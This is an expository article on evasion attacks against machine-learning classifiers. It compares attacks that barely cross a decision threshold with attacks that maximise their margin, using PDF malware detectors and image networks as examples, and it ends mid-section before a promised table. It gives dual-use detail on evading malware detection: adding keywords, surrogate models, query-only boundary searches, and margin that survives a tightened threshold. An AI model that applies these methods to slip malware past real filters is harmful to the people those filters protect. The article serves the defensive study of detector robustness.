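# Evasion attacks on classifiers and the choice of decision threshold

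## What are an evasion attack, a score and a decision threshold?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and a machine-learning classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained classifier give it the wrong label. For example, spammers misspell suspicious words to get past filters, and malware authors add harmless content to their files to avoid detection. Research on these attacks goes back at least to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could defeat the linear classifiers then used to filter spam (Biggio and Roli, *Wild Patterns*, 2017).

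Most detectors of this kind compute a number for each input and compare it with a cut-off. The defender can therefore respond to evasion with very little effort by moving the cut-off. This causes more false alarms, and how much it helps depends on the attacker's goal.

### A malicious PDF and its score

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) describes a typical case. An attacker wants to email malware to a victim and hides it in a PDF, because people open PDFs more readily than other attachments. The email provider runs a detector on every attachment. The attacker knows nothing about how the detector works, but can send test files to their own account and see which ones arrive.

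A PDF consists mostly of objects that refer to one another. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one object contains the keyword /OpenAction, which specifies what the PDF reader should do when the file opens, and points to a second object that holds malicious JavaScript. Harmless PDFs contain JavaScript too, so no single keyword can determine whether a PDF is malicious, and a detector has to combine many features.

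Two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, appear often in this literature. PDFrate is a collection of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree uses 43 of 202 features, such as keywords, metadata and the positions of objects, and votes "malicious" or "benign". PDFrate outputs the fraction of trees that vote "malicious". Hidost is a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes with as wide a gap as possible. It uses 6,087 features that describe paths through the file's hierarchy of objects, and it outputs the file's distance from the boundary, which is positive on the malicious side.

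Both outputs are scores. Write s(x) for the score of an input x, with higher values meaning "more likely malicious", and t for the threshold. The rule is:

flag x if s(x) ≥ t.

PDFrate's default threshold is 0.5 and Hidost's is 0. If 620 of PDFrate's 1,000 trees vote that a file is malicious, the file scores 0.62, so PDFrate flags it at a threshold of t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.7. A score need not be a probability. PDFrate's score is a share of votes, and Hidost's is a distance that can be negative.

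### What a threshold does to the error rates

A detector's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious inputs that it fails to flag, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines them, respectively, as the probability of no alarm given an attack and the probability of an alarm given no attack.

Suppose a mail server receives 1,000 malicious and 100,000 benign PDFs. The counts below are invented for illustration.

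| Threshold t | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 950 | 50 | 100 | 99,900 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 998 | 2 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates that one threshold produces. Lowering t can only add flagged files, so the FNR cannot rise and the FPR cannot fall. A lower threshold is therefore stricter, or more conservative. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of malicious files caught (1 − FNR) against the FPR for all possible values of t. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve. Reducing both error rates at once requires a different curve, which takes a better detector or easier inputs.

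A stricter threshold is lower in some papers and higher in others, which can confuse readers who compare them. For a malware score, stricter means lower, so Dang and colleagues harden Hidost by lowering its threshold from 0 to −0.75. Other systems accept an input only if their confidence that it is benign is at least some level c, so stricter means higher. The two rules can be equivalent. If confidence in "benign" is 1 − s(x), then requiring at least c means passing only files with s(x) ≤ 1 − c, and raising c from 0.5 to 0.7 is the same as lowering t from 0.5 to 0.3 (apart from files exactly on the threshold).

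Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, assembled 3.2 million files in six formats and trained a standard detector on the earlier ones. At one operating point, an FPR of 1%, it caught 94.48% of the malware among files from the following twelve weeks. They also trained a detector on PDFs alone. The area under its ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one, was 0.9912. It dropped to 0.9066 when they replaced the malicious test PDFs with 805 that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had initially detected.

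The result matters even if nobody built those 805 files to evade that particular classifier. An ROC curve describes a detector's performance on a particular population of inputs, so an attacker who alters the malicious inputs alters the curve. Even without an attacker, the curve from test data can be a poor match for live performance. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warns against using that curve to choose a threshold, because live traffic is more varied and the same operating point may be hard to reach in practice. It recommends setting the threshold on separate validation data.

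### The base rate

The FPR is a share of benign files, which usually far outnumber malicious ones. The base rate is the proportion of inputs that are malicious. In the middle row of the table, the detector has error rates of only 1%, yet it raises 1,000 false alarms alongside 990 true ones. Arp and colleagues use the same rates and class ratio to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are.

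With p for the base rate, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR].

Half the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, and at the operating point above, about 99 of every 100 alarms on that set would be correct. If the same detector, at the same threshold, scanned files with one malicious file for every hundred benign ones, slightly fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. With one malicious file for every thousand benign ones, about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

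*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to network security and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that there was still no clear understanding of what a "low" rate would be, and put the false alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one per hundred benign events. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%.

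Using a stricter threshold as a defence also increases false alarms. In the table, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.3 catches eight more malicious files but flags 4,000 more benign ones. A defender who already struggles with false alarms can therefore lower the threshold only slightly.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes x after training and leaves the model and its threshold as they are. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the model itself, and so changes the function s. For example, an attacker might slip mislabelled PDFs into the collection from which a detector learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by whether they occur in training or deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker first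 plants examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger pattern and later adds the trigger to an input. The question of where to set the threshold is clearest for pure evasion, where the defender can still trust that s is the function they trained.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Whether a detector is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The version most common in this field comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013), and Biggio and Roli later described it more fully.

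An attacker with full knowledge (a "white-box" attacker) has the features, the trained model and its parameters, and can compute s(x) for any candidate file before sending it. Few real attackers have this much knowledge, but researchers assume it because it shows the worst case.

With partial knowledge, the attacker may know which features the detector uses and what type of model it is, but have neither the trained model nor its data. Such an attacker usually builds a surrogate model, which imitates the target. The attacker collects some files, labels them (ideally by submitting them to the target and recording its classifications), trains a classifier on them, and designs the attack against that classifier. The attack often transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, and evaded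 the target almost as often as with full knowledge. But a surrogate only estimates s, so an input that barely passes the surrogate may not pass the target. An attacker with partial knowledge therefore has a reason to aim well beyond the boundary even if the defender never changes the threshold.

An attacker may also be able to do nothing except query the system. Some systems return the score, which shows whether each change is helping. Others return only the decision, as in the email case, where the attacker also has to succeed before the provider blocks the account. Dang and colleagues built an attack for systems that return only the decision, and for most of their malicious PDFs it needed fewer than 500 queries to get past PDFrate. Researchers call attacks that rely only on queries "black-box" or even "zero-knowledge". Biggio and Roli object that "zero-knowledge" is an exaggeration, since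 the attacker must at least know what sort of change could matter. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that watches how a program behaves.

Real attackers can use simpler methods than these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

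Capability covers how much the attacker may change and in what ways. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of change, d, so d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original file and x′ is the altered one. Biggio and colleagues write d_max for the budget and use ε for something else. For PDFs, they counted added keywords, so a budget of 20 lets the attacker add up to 20, and they tried budgets from 0 to 50.

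The PDF format also restricts the attacker. Appending new objects to a PDF is easy, because the format lets a file carry later versions of itself, but removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed each keyword count to rise but not fall. An attack must also leave the malware working. Dang and colleagues checked this by running altered files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, which took about 45 seconds per test. Such limits can protect a detector more than its threshold does if the attacker cannot remove or outweigh the features that reveal malware.

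### What the attacker wants

Biggio and Roli call evasion an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker wants a malicious input to get through while the system keeps working normally for everyone else. Other attackers want to disable the system or extract private information from it.

An evasion attack succeeds with any score below t. But Biggio and colleagues observed that attacks which only just cross the boundary are "easily thwarted by slightly adjusting the decision threshold", and concluded that a better attacker would look for the input that the classifier gets wrong with the highest confidence. They used this argument to justify the design of their own attack, but did not test it by moving a threshold.

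Suppose a malicious PDF scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. A boundary-crossing attack makes the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold, and stops at, say, 0.49. If the defender then lowers the threshold to 0.45, the detector flags the file, at least until the attacker notices and builds a new one. A margin-maximising attack uses all the changes it is allowed to push the score down, and may reach 0.10. To flag that file, the defender would have to lower the threshold to 0.10, which might also flag many harmless files.

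It is worth modelling both attackers who change as little as possible and attackers who use their whole budget of changes. Much of the research on images looks for the smallest change that alters a label. Biggio and Roli trace this to work on how sensitive neural networks are to their inputs, which was never meant as a security test, and they consider it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally changed. They are surely right about an attacker who is free to use the whole budget. But each change may break the malware or make a spam message harder to read, so an attacker who believes the threshold will stay where it is has no reason to make more changes than necessary.

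So the defender needs to know how well a stricter threshold counters each of these attacks and how many more false positives it produces.

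## How does an attack that only just crosses the boundary work?

With one score and one threshold, a boundary-crossing attack has to solve this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < t.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image, in straight-line distance, that would make a classifier with many classes assign it a given wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. An exact solution is hard to find for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the target label, and searched over the weight.

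They were testing whether networks are stable, meaning that a tiny change to an image doesn't change its label, and were not modelling an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what networks learn, and expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the background or the object. The changes needed were almost invisible. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified.

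Most of these networks chose the class with the highest score, so they had no separate threshold to move. The question of how moving the threshold affects a minimal change arises only when the same mathematics is applied to a detector.

### The linear case

For a linear detector the problem has an exact solution. Let s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of feature weights and b is a constant. A change r alters the score by w·r, so to reach the threshold the attacker needs w·r = −(s(x) − t). A change of length ‖r‖ can lower the score by at most ‖w‖‖r‖, and it achieves this only when it points directly against w. The smallest change therefore has length

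(s(x) − t)/‖w‖,

and the change itself is r = −(s(x) − t)w/‖w‖². Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give this formula and build an attack on it.

If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and t = 10, the input x = (2.4, 2.2) scores 16. The length of w is 5, so the distance to the threshold is (16 − 10)/5 = 1.2. Changing x by (−0.72, −0.96) moves it to (1.68, 1.24), where the score is exactly 10. The detector flags scores of 10, so the attacker has to move the input very slightly further.

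The smallest change that crosses the boundary depends on how the attacker measures change. Biggio and colleagues argue that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. In the example, an attacker who wants to minimise the total change across both features (the ℓ1 norm) should change only the second feature, which has the larger weight, by 6/4 = 1.5. The early attacks on spam filters similarly altered the words with the largest weights first. If only the largest change to any single feature matters (the ℓ∞ norm), the attacker lowers both features by 6/7, or about 0.86. Straight-line distance is the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many features change.

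Most detectors are not linear, but a smooth score is nearly linear over short distances. DeepFool therefore uses the score's gradient, which gives the direction and rate of its steepest rise, as w. It applies the formula, moves to the resulting point and repeats until the label changes. This can end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 to cross it. Against GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, the change averaged 0.19% of the image's length, with both treated as vectors of pixel values. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

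### Fast Minimum-Norm, step by step

Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced a more refined search, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which works with all four norms. FMN keeps a current change and a radius R, which limits how large that change may be. (The paper writes ε for the radius. Here ε is the attacker's real budget, whereas FMN adjusts R as it goes.) For a detector with one score, it works as follows:

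1. Start from the original input and compute its score and gradient.
2. Until some altered input has passed, set R to the size of the current change plus the estimated distance still to go. The estimate is the linear formula, with the gradient in place of w.
3. Take a step in the direction that lowers the score. If the change is now larger than R, cut it back to R, and clip any feature that has left its valid range.
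4. If the altered input passes, record it if it is the smallest change so far, and shrink R by a small percentage.
5. If it fails but an earlier one passed, increase R by a small percentage.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, with smaller and smaller steps and adjustments to R, and return the smallest change that passed.

The table applies steps 4 and 5 to the linear example, using invented percentages. Each change is as large as R allows and points directly opposite to w.

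| Radius R | Score | Result at t = 10 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.300 | 9.50 | passes | shrink by 5% |
| 1.235 | 9.83 | passes | shrink by 5% |
| 1.173 | 10.13 | flagged | grow by 3% |
| 1.208 | 9.96 | passes | shrink by 2% |
| 1.184 | 10.08 | flagged | grow by 1% |

After five rounds, the best change has size 1.208, close to the true minimum of 1.2, and the changed input scores only 0.04 below the threshold. Step 3 lowers the score as far as it can within the radius, as a margin-maximising attack does. But FMN shrinks the radius whenever the score is below the threshold, so the final input is only just across the boundary.

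Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven image classifiers, using 1,000 test images per dataset. FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps. Against one network trained to resist attacks, FMN came within 10% of its final result in 22 to 48 queries, depending on the norm. Changing eight input values was enough to fool that network on half the images.

Biggio and Roli favour high-confidence attacks for testing security, but they also co-wrote the FMN paper, which prefers minimum-norm attacks for measuring robustness. I see no real conflict between the two preferences as long as the threshold stays fixed. An attacker with budget ε can evade the detector if and only if the smallest successful change is no larger than ε, so one minimum distance per input gives the evasion rate at every budget. At a fixed threshold, both kinds of attack show whether an attacker can evade the detector within a given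 budget, but they produce different inputs, and moving the threshold affects those inputs differently.

### Which attacks find the smallest changes?

Any change that evades the classifier gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that would. A defender who tests with a weak attack will therefore overestimate how large a change evasion requires.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark took the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and scored each attack by how closely it matched these best results across all limits on the size of the change, with 100% for a perfect match. Scores depended heavily on the software used. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its original implementation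 but about 26% in another library, whose default settings used too many passes on restarts.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, then combined attacks into ensembles, which they selected using 17 defended classifiers and tested on 13 others. The last column below gives the attack that received the most queries in their largest ensembles, which had 12,000 queries each.

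| Norm | Best single attack in Cinà and colleagues (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet images) | Largest share of queries in Scionis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero / σ-zero | σ-zero, 8,500 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD / APGD | APGD_min, 9,000 |
| ℓ2 | DDN / DDN | PDGD, 6,100 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_t / APGD_t | APGD_min, 7,500 |

FMN is no longer the leading attack. It came second under ℓ0 in AttackBench, and in the newer ensembles it received 1,000 queries under ℓ∞, 300 under each of ℓ0 and ℓ1, and none under ℓ2. DDN, the best single ℓ2 attack in AttackBench, was available but is missing from the ℓ2 ensemble. An ensemble can leave out the best single attack because it gains most from attacks that succeed where its other members do badly.

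APGD is designed to maximize the classifier's loss within a fixed budget. Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeded. Scionis and colleagues designed APGD_min, which instead adjusts the budget during a single run, much as FMN does.

Both benchmarks cover image classifiers whose gradients the attacker can compute. I am wary of applying the rankings to malware, where changes often come in whole units and the file has to keep working.

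### Searching with only accept or reject answers

An attacker who can only see whether an input passed has no gradient to follow. Two inputs that pass get the same answer, even if one scores 9.9 and the other 2. The answer changes only at the boundary, so queries are informative there.

*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a simple search for structured data, such as rows in a table. The attacker tries larger and larger random changes until the label flips, and keeps the last input that failed and the first that succeeded. The attacker then tests the midpoint between them, uses it to replace whichever of the two had the same result, and repeats this until the two are very close together. The search returns the final input that succeeded.

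Suppose an attacker does this in the linear example, moving directly against w, and starts with a successful change of size 3. Each query halves the gap, so after ten queries it is 3/1,024, or about 0.003. The final input therefore scores at most about 0.015 below the threshold, whereas the first successful input scored 1, which is 9 below it.

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), also improves the direction of the change. It starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be an image of random noise. It takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original image, and keeps the new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong. The attack adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, which keeps it close to the boundary. It stops when it can get no closer to the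 original. Although the attack used only the final labels, its typical change on three ImageNet classifiers was between those of two well-known gradient attacks, larger than DeepFool's but smaller than Carlini and Wagner's.

These searches end near the boundary because they are designed to keep the change small. An attacker who accepts a larger change can stop at the first success, or keep going in the same direction after crossing. But if the classifier returns only accept or reject, the attacker cannot measure how much margin the larger change has gained.

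### What happens when the threshold moves?

Biggio and colleagues claimed that slightly adjusting the threshold easily defeats attacks that only just cross it. In the linear example, DeepFool's extra 2% makes the change 1.224 and the score 9.88. The detector flags this input if the defender lowers t from 10 to 8, but lowering it to 9.88 would be enough. In general, lowering the threshold by Δ catches an old attack input x′ if Δ ≥ t − s(x′), so a tiny shift can catch many inputs just below the old threshold.

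This works against attacks that were built for the old threshold and have not been rebuilt since. It can help, for instance, against malicious files that are already in circulation but that attackers no longer update.

An attacker who rebuilds for t = 8 needs a change of (16 − 8)/5 = 1.6 instead of 1.2. For a linear detector the extra effort is always

Δ/‖w‖,

which here is 2/5 = 0.4. The shift to 9.88, which was enough to catch the stale input, adds only 0.024 to the smallest change, or 2%. So the claim is right about stale attacks, but a slight adjustment adds only slightly to the work of an attacker who rebuilds.

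For a curved score, dividing Δ by the length of the gradient near the boundary gives a rough estimate of the extra distance, so the same Δ can require very different amounts of effort. Many neural networks convert an internal score into a probability using the logistic function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.4, the attacker must reduce the internal score by a further 0.41, compared with 2.4 if it is lowered from 0.10 to 0.01, a slightly smaller change in probability.

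An old attack can survive a small shift in the threshold if its score happens to fall far enough below the original one. Suppose each keyword that an attacker adds to a file lowers its score by 0.8. Starting from 16, seven keywords give 10.4, which the detector flags, and eight give 9.6, which passes. If the defender lowers the threshold from 10 to 9.7, the eight-keyword file still passes. If the defender lowers it to 9.5, the detector flags that file, and the attacker needs a ninth keyword. A file designed against a surrogate model may also happen to score well below the real threshold.

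How much the extra effort matters depends on what limits the attacker. Computing time is unlikely to be the limit for someone who has the model, because FMN needs so few steps. Queries to a live system are more likely to be, because the attacker has to notice that the old input no longer works and then find the new boundary, perhaps with an account that the provider may block. But the direction of the old change is still a promising one to search, and if the detector is close to linear, going a little further along it may be enough.

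The extra change may also spoil the attack, and if there is a hard limit on what the attacker can alter, a modest shift in the threshold may make evasion impossible. Suppose the attacker in the linear example can lower only the first feature, and cannot take it below zero. At t = 10 the attacker needs to reduce that feature from 2.4 to just under 0.4, which is possible. At t = 8 no permitted change is enough, because the input still scores 8.8 when the feature is zero.

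Without such a limit, the attacker can rebuild the attack after every threshold shift. An attacker who expects the threshold to move can also prepare by using more of the budget at the start to push the score well below the current threshold.

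## How does an attack that maximises its margin work?

A margin-maximising attack spends the whole budget on making the score as low as possible. Biggio and colleagues wrote this in 2013 as the problem

minimise s(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score within a fixed distance of the original. In the boundary-crossing problem, by contrast, the attacker looks for the closest input that meets a limit on the score. The search for the lowest score doesn't involve the threshold t, so the attacker can build the altered input without knowing t. Wherever the defender sets t, no other input within the distance budget is more likely to pass.

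The score drop, A, is the largest amount an attacker with a given budget can lower an input's score. An ideal attack lowers the input's score from s(x) to s(x) − A, so the detector flags the input only if the threshold t is at most s(x) − A.

For a linear detector, a change of length ε lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖, so A = ε‖w‖. In the running example, w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2.4, 2.2), which scores 16. With ε = 2, the best change is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the input to (1.2, 0.6) and lowers the score to 6, so A is 10. DeepFool's input is flagged once t is lowered to 9.88, but this one still evades at t = 8 and is flagged only if t is 6 or lower. However, the attacker has to make a change of length 2 instead of 1.224.

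The score drop also depends on how the attacker measures change. If the budget of 2 limits the total change across both features, the attacker should use it all on the second feature, and A is 8. If it limits only the change to each feature, the attacker can lower both by 2, and A is 14.

### Gradient descent, and where it goes wrong

A curved score has no such formula, so Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent:

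1. Start from the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the score and take a step of fixed length in the opposite direction.
3. If the input is now further than ε from the original, pull it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers the score noticeably.

The attack keeps trying to lower the score after the sample crosses the threshold. For PDFs, where keyword counts are whole numbers, it picks the permitted change that best matches the direction in which the score falls fastest. On a linear detector that direction never changes, so the attack keeps adding the keyword that lowers the score most, usually /Linearized in the experiments, until its count reaches the maximum, and then moves on to the next keyword.

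Gradient descent can stall where the score is flat. If a neural network produces its score s with the logistic function, the slope of that last step is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. When the network is very confident that a file is malicious, the attack may therefore stop near its starting point. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured this effect on image classifiers. For one objective based on the network's probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the closest successful attack. They got better results from the logits, the class scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, a lower logit margin always means a lower probability, so the attacker can minimise the margin instead.

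The search can also move into regions without training data. Training shapes the score only near the training examples, and elsewhere it can be high or low more or less by chance. The descent may therefore end at a point that resembles no real file and that the detector still flags. This is a particular problem for an attacker who uses a surrogate model, because there is little to make the surrogate's scores match the target's in those regions.

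Biggio and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term, which rewards inputs that resemble benign ones. The attacker minimises

s(x′) − (λ/n) Σ k((x′ − xᵢ)/h),

where the xᵢ are n benign examples. The function k is largest when x′ coincides with a benign example and fades with distance, h sets how quickly it fades, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The sum estimates how densely benign examples surround x′, so the term draws the search towards places where benign inputs are common.

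They demonstrated this by altering a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The result only weakly resembled a 7 without mimicry, but adding mimicry made it look like a mixture of the two digits. Mimicry also made the score fall more slowly, because part of the change went towards making the image resemble a 7.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used another method to deal with bad starting points in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They ran the descent from the original input and also from a random example of the opposite class, after moving that example to the nearest permitted point.

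### The PDF experiment of 2013

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on 500 malicious PDFs from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They averaged the results over five random splits of the files into equal training and test sets. They represented each file as a list of about 100 keyword counts, which the attacker could only increase. For each budget, they measured the FNR at the threshold that gave an FPR of 0.5%.

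The attack almost always evaded a linear support vector machine after 5 to 10 additions. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was more secure but behaved similarly. Attacks built on the small surrogates did nearly as well.

Neural networks seemed much harder to evade largely because the attack stalled on them. Their scores were so flat away from the boundary that, for many malicious files, the descent could not begin. The mimicry term gave the descent a direction to follow, and the attack then succeeded much more often. The same term made the attack less efficient against the linear machines, which were already easy to evade.

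Biggio and Roli describe a similar case of false reassurance from the same year. Šrndić and Laskov had built a PDF detector with a nonlinear boundary, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

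The 2013 experiment is small by current standards. Each test set held about 250 benign files, so a false positive rate of 0.5% means about one false alarm, and one unusual file could shift the threshold considerably. The results also include evasion counts only at that rate, and not the scores of the files that evaded detection. Still, under the largest limit of 50 additions, an attacker who needs 10 to cross the boundary can use the other 40 to increase the margin.

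### Several classes, and a margin the attacker chooses

When a classifier has more than two classes, there is one score for each class, and the input gets the label with the highest. Write fₗ(x) for the score of class l, and let k be the true class. In the version that Biggio and Roli give, the attacker looks for the permitted change that maximises

(the largest fₗ(x′) among the wrong classes) − fₖ(x′).

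The attack increases the difference between the highest score of any wrong class and the score of the correct class. The label is wrong as soon as this difference is positive, but the attack continues to increase it. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label maximises the lead of that class over all the others.

Carlini and Wagner's attack lets the attacker choose the margin. It minimises the squared distance plus a constant times

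max(best other logit − target logit, −κ),

where the target is the label the attacker wants. While the target class leads by less than κ, increasing its lead makes this term smaller. Once the lead reaches κ, the term stops falling, and only the distance is left to reduce. A search over the constant finds a small value at which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments and raised it to test transfer.

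For a detector with one score, the equivalent problem is to minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ t − κ, which is a boundary-crossing attack on a threshold that is stricter by κ. In the linear example with t = 10, κ = 2 requires a change of 1.6, which lowers the score to 8. With κ = 4, the change is 2 and the score is 6, so the attack produces the same input as the margin-maximising attack with a budget of 2. Biggio and colleagues maximise the margin within a fixed distance, while Carlini and Wagner minimise the distance needed to reach a fixed margin.

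### What one run of each attack reveals

At a known threshold, ideal attacks of both kinds succeed on the same inputs for a given budget, but a tester can learn different things from one run of each.

The table covers several budgets and thresholds for the linear example.

| Budget ε | Lowest score | t = 10 | t = 8 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | evades | flagged | flagged |
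| 2.0 | 6.0 | evades | evades | flagged |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | evades | evades | evades |
| Budget needed | | over 1.2 | over 1.6 | over 2.0 |

One run of a margin-maximising attack finds the lowest score for one budget, and comparing that score with each threshold fills in the budget's row of the table. A minimum-distance attack finds the budget needed at one threshold, so each run fills in a column instead.

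The more useful type of attack depends on what the tester wants to vary. Most research on images keeps the decision rule fixed and varies the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends minimum-distance attacks for this because they need only one run per input. The tester can then count how many of the distances fall within each budget. An attack that maximises the classifier's loss needs a separate run for each budget, unless the tester searches for the smallest successful budget for each input.

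If a defender who is choosing a threshold can settle on a realistic attack budget, they can run the margin-maximising attack once on each malicious input and record the resulting score. For any threshold t, the FNR under attack is the share of these scores below t. Minimum-distance inputs built for t = 10 cannot give the FNR at other thresholds, because almost all of them score just under 10.

Real attacks are not ideal, so either kind may find an evasion that the other misses. The defender's estimate of the FNR under attack is therefore a lower bound.

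For the attacker, margin is insurance. Suppose the defender may lower the threshold by up to Δ, and the attacker's estimate of the score may be too low by up to e. The input is certain to pass only if its estimated score is below

t − Δ − e.

At t = 10, the input that scores 6 still evades the classifier if the threshold falls, its score rises, or both, as long as the changes add up to less than 4. DeepFool's input has a margin of only 0.12. But an attacker who knows t exactly, and can easily rebuild the attack whenever t changes, gains nothing from the extra margin and still has to change the input more.

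### Is minimal change a misconception?

Biggio and Roli object to minimal changes because they think a security test should show what happens as the attacker becomes stronger. They recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots a classifier's performance against the size of the change the attacker may make. They illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on unaltered inputs, but its accuracy falls faster as the permitted change grows, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other.

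They also argue that minimally changed examples can give guarantees only against an average level of change, not the worst case. This is a fair criticism of studies that report only an average. Cinà and colleagues note that evaluations of minimum-norm attacks usually give the mean or median distance, and the median shows only the budget at which half the attacks succeed. But one can draw the whole security evaluation curve from the full list of distances.

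Scionis and colleagues, whose team includes Biggio and Roli, now draw the curve this way. They found that rankings based on a single budget are unstable. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, changing the ℓ2 budget moved 17 defended classifiers by at least five places in the ranking.

There is also a good case for using minimal changes to measure sensitivity, which is what Szegedy and colleagues wanted to study. The smallest change that alters a label is a property of the classifier and the input, so measuring it doesn't require choosing a realistic budget first, which for photographs would be somewhat arbitrary.

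It is a mistake to assume that an attacker will send the minimally changed input. This assumption is especially misleading when testing a stricter threshold, because attacks built to just cross the old threshold make the defence look far better than it is. Other defences have failed for a similar reason. Biggio and Roli cite work by Carlini and Wagner in which high-confidence attacks broke several defences proposed against minimal changes.

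### Margin in score and distance in input space

An input can have a large score margin and still be close to the boundary. For a linear detector, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖w‖. The input that scores 6 has a margin of 4 at t = 10 and lies 0.8 from the boundary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by 100 would increase the margin to 400 but leave the distance and every decision unchanged.

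Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, but the average size of the change their attack needed had almost no correlation with the setting that controls this increase. A value of κ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's scores.

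The difference matters because some defences test points near an input. In region classification, proposed by Cao and Gong, the system classifies many slightly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. An input changed just enough to be misclassified sits beside the decision boundary, so most of its copies tend to fall back on the correct side.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, built an attack called OptMargin to evade such voting. It looks for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel both the altered input and 19 copies of it, each shifted in a different fixed direction. The attack therefore requires some space between the altered input and the decision boundary, but because κ is set to 0, it doesn't require any particular score margin.

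The table gives their results for normally trained networks. The size of the change is its root mean square over pixels, on a scale of 0 to 1 for digits and 0 to 255 for photographs. The accuracy figures come from 100 test images of each kind, with region classification in use.

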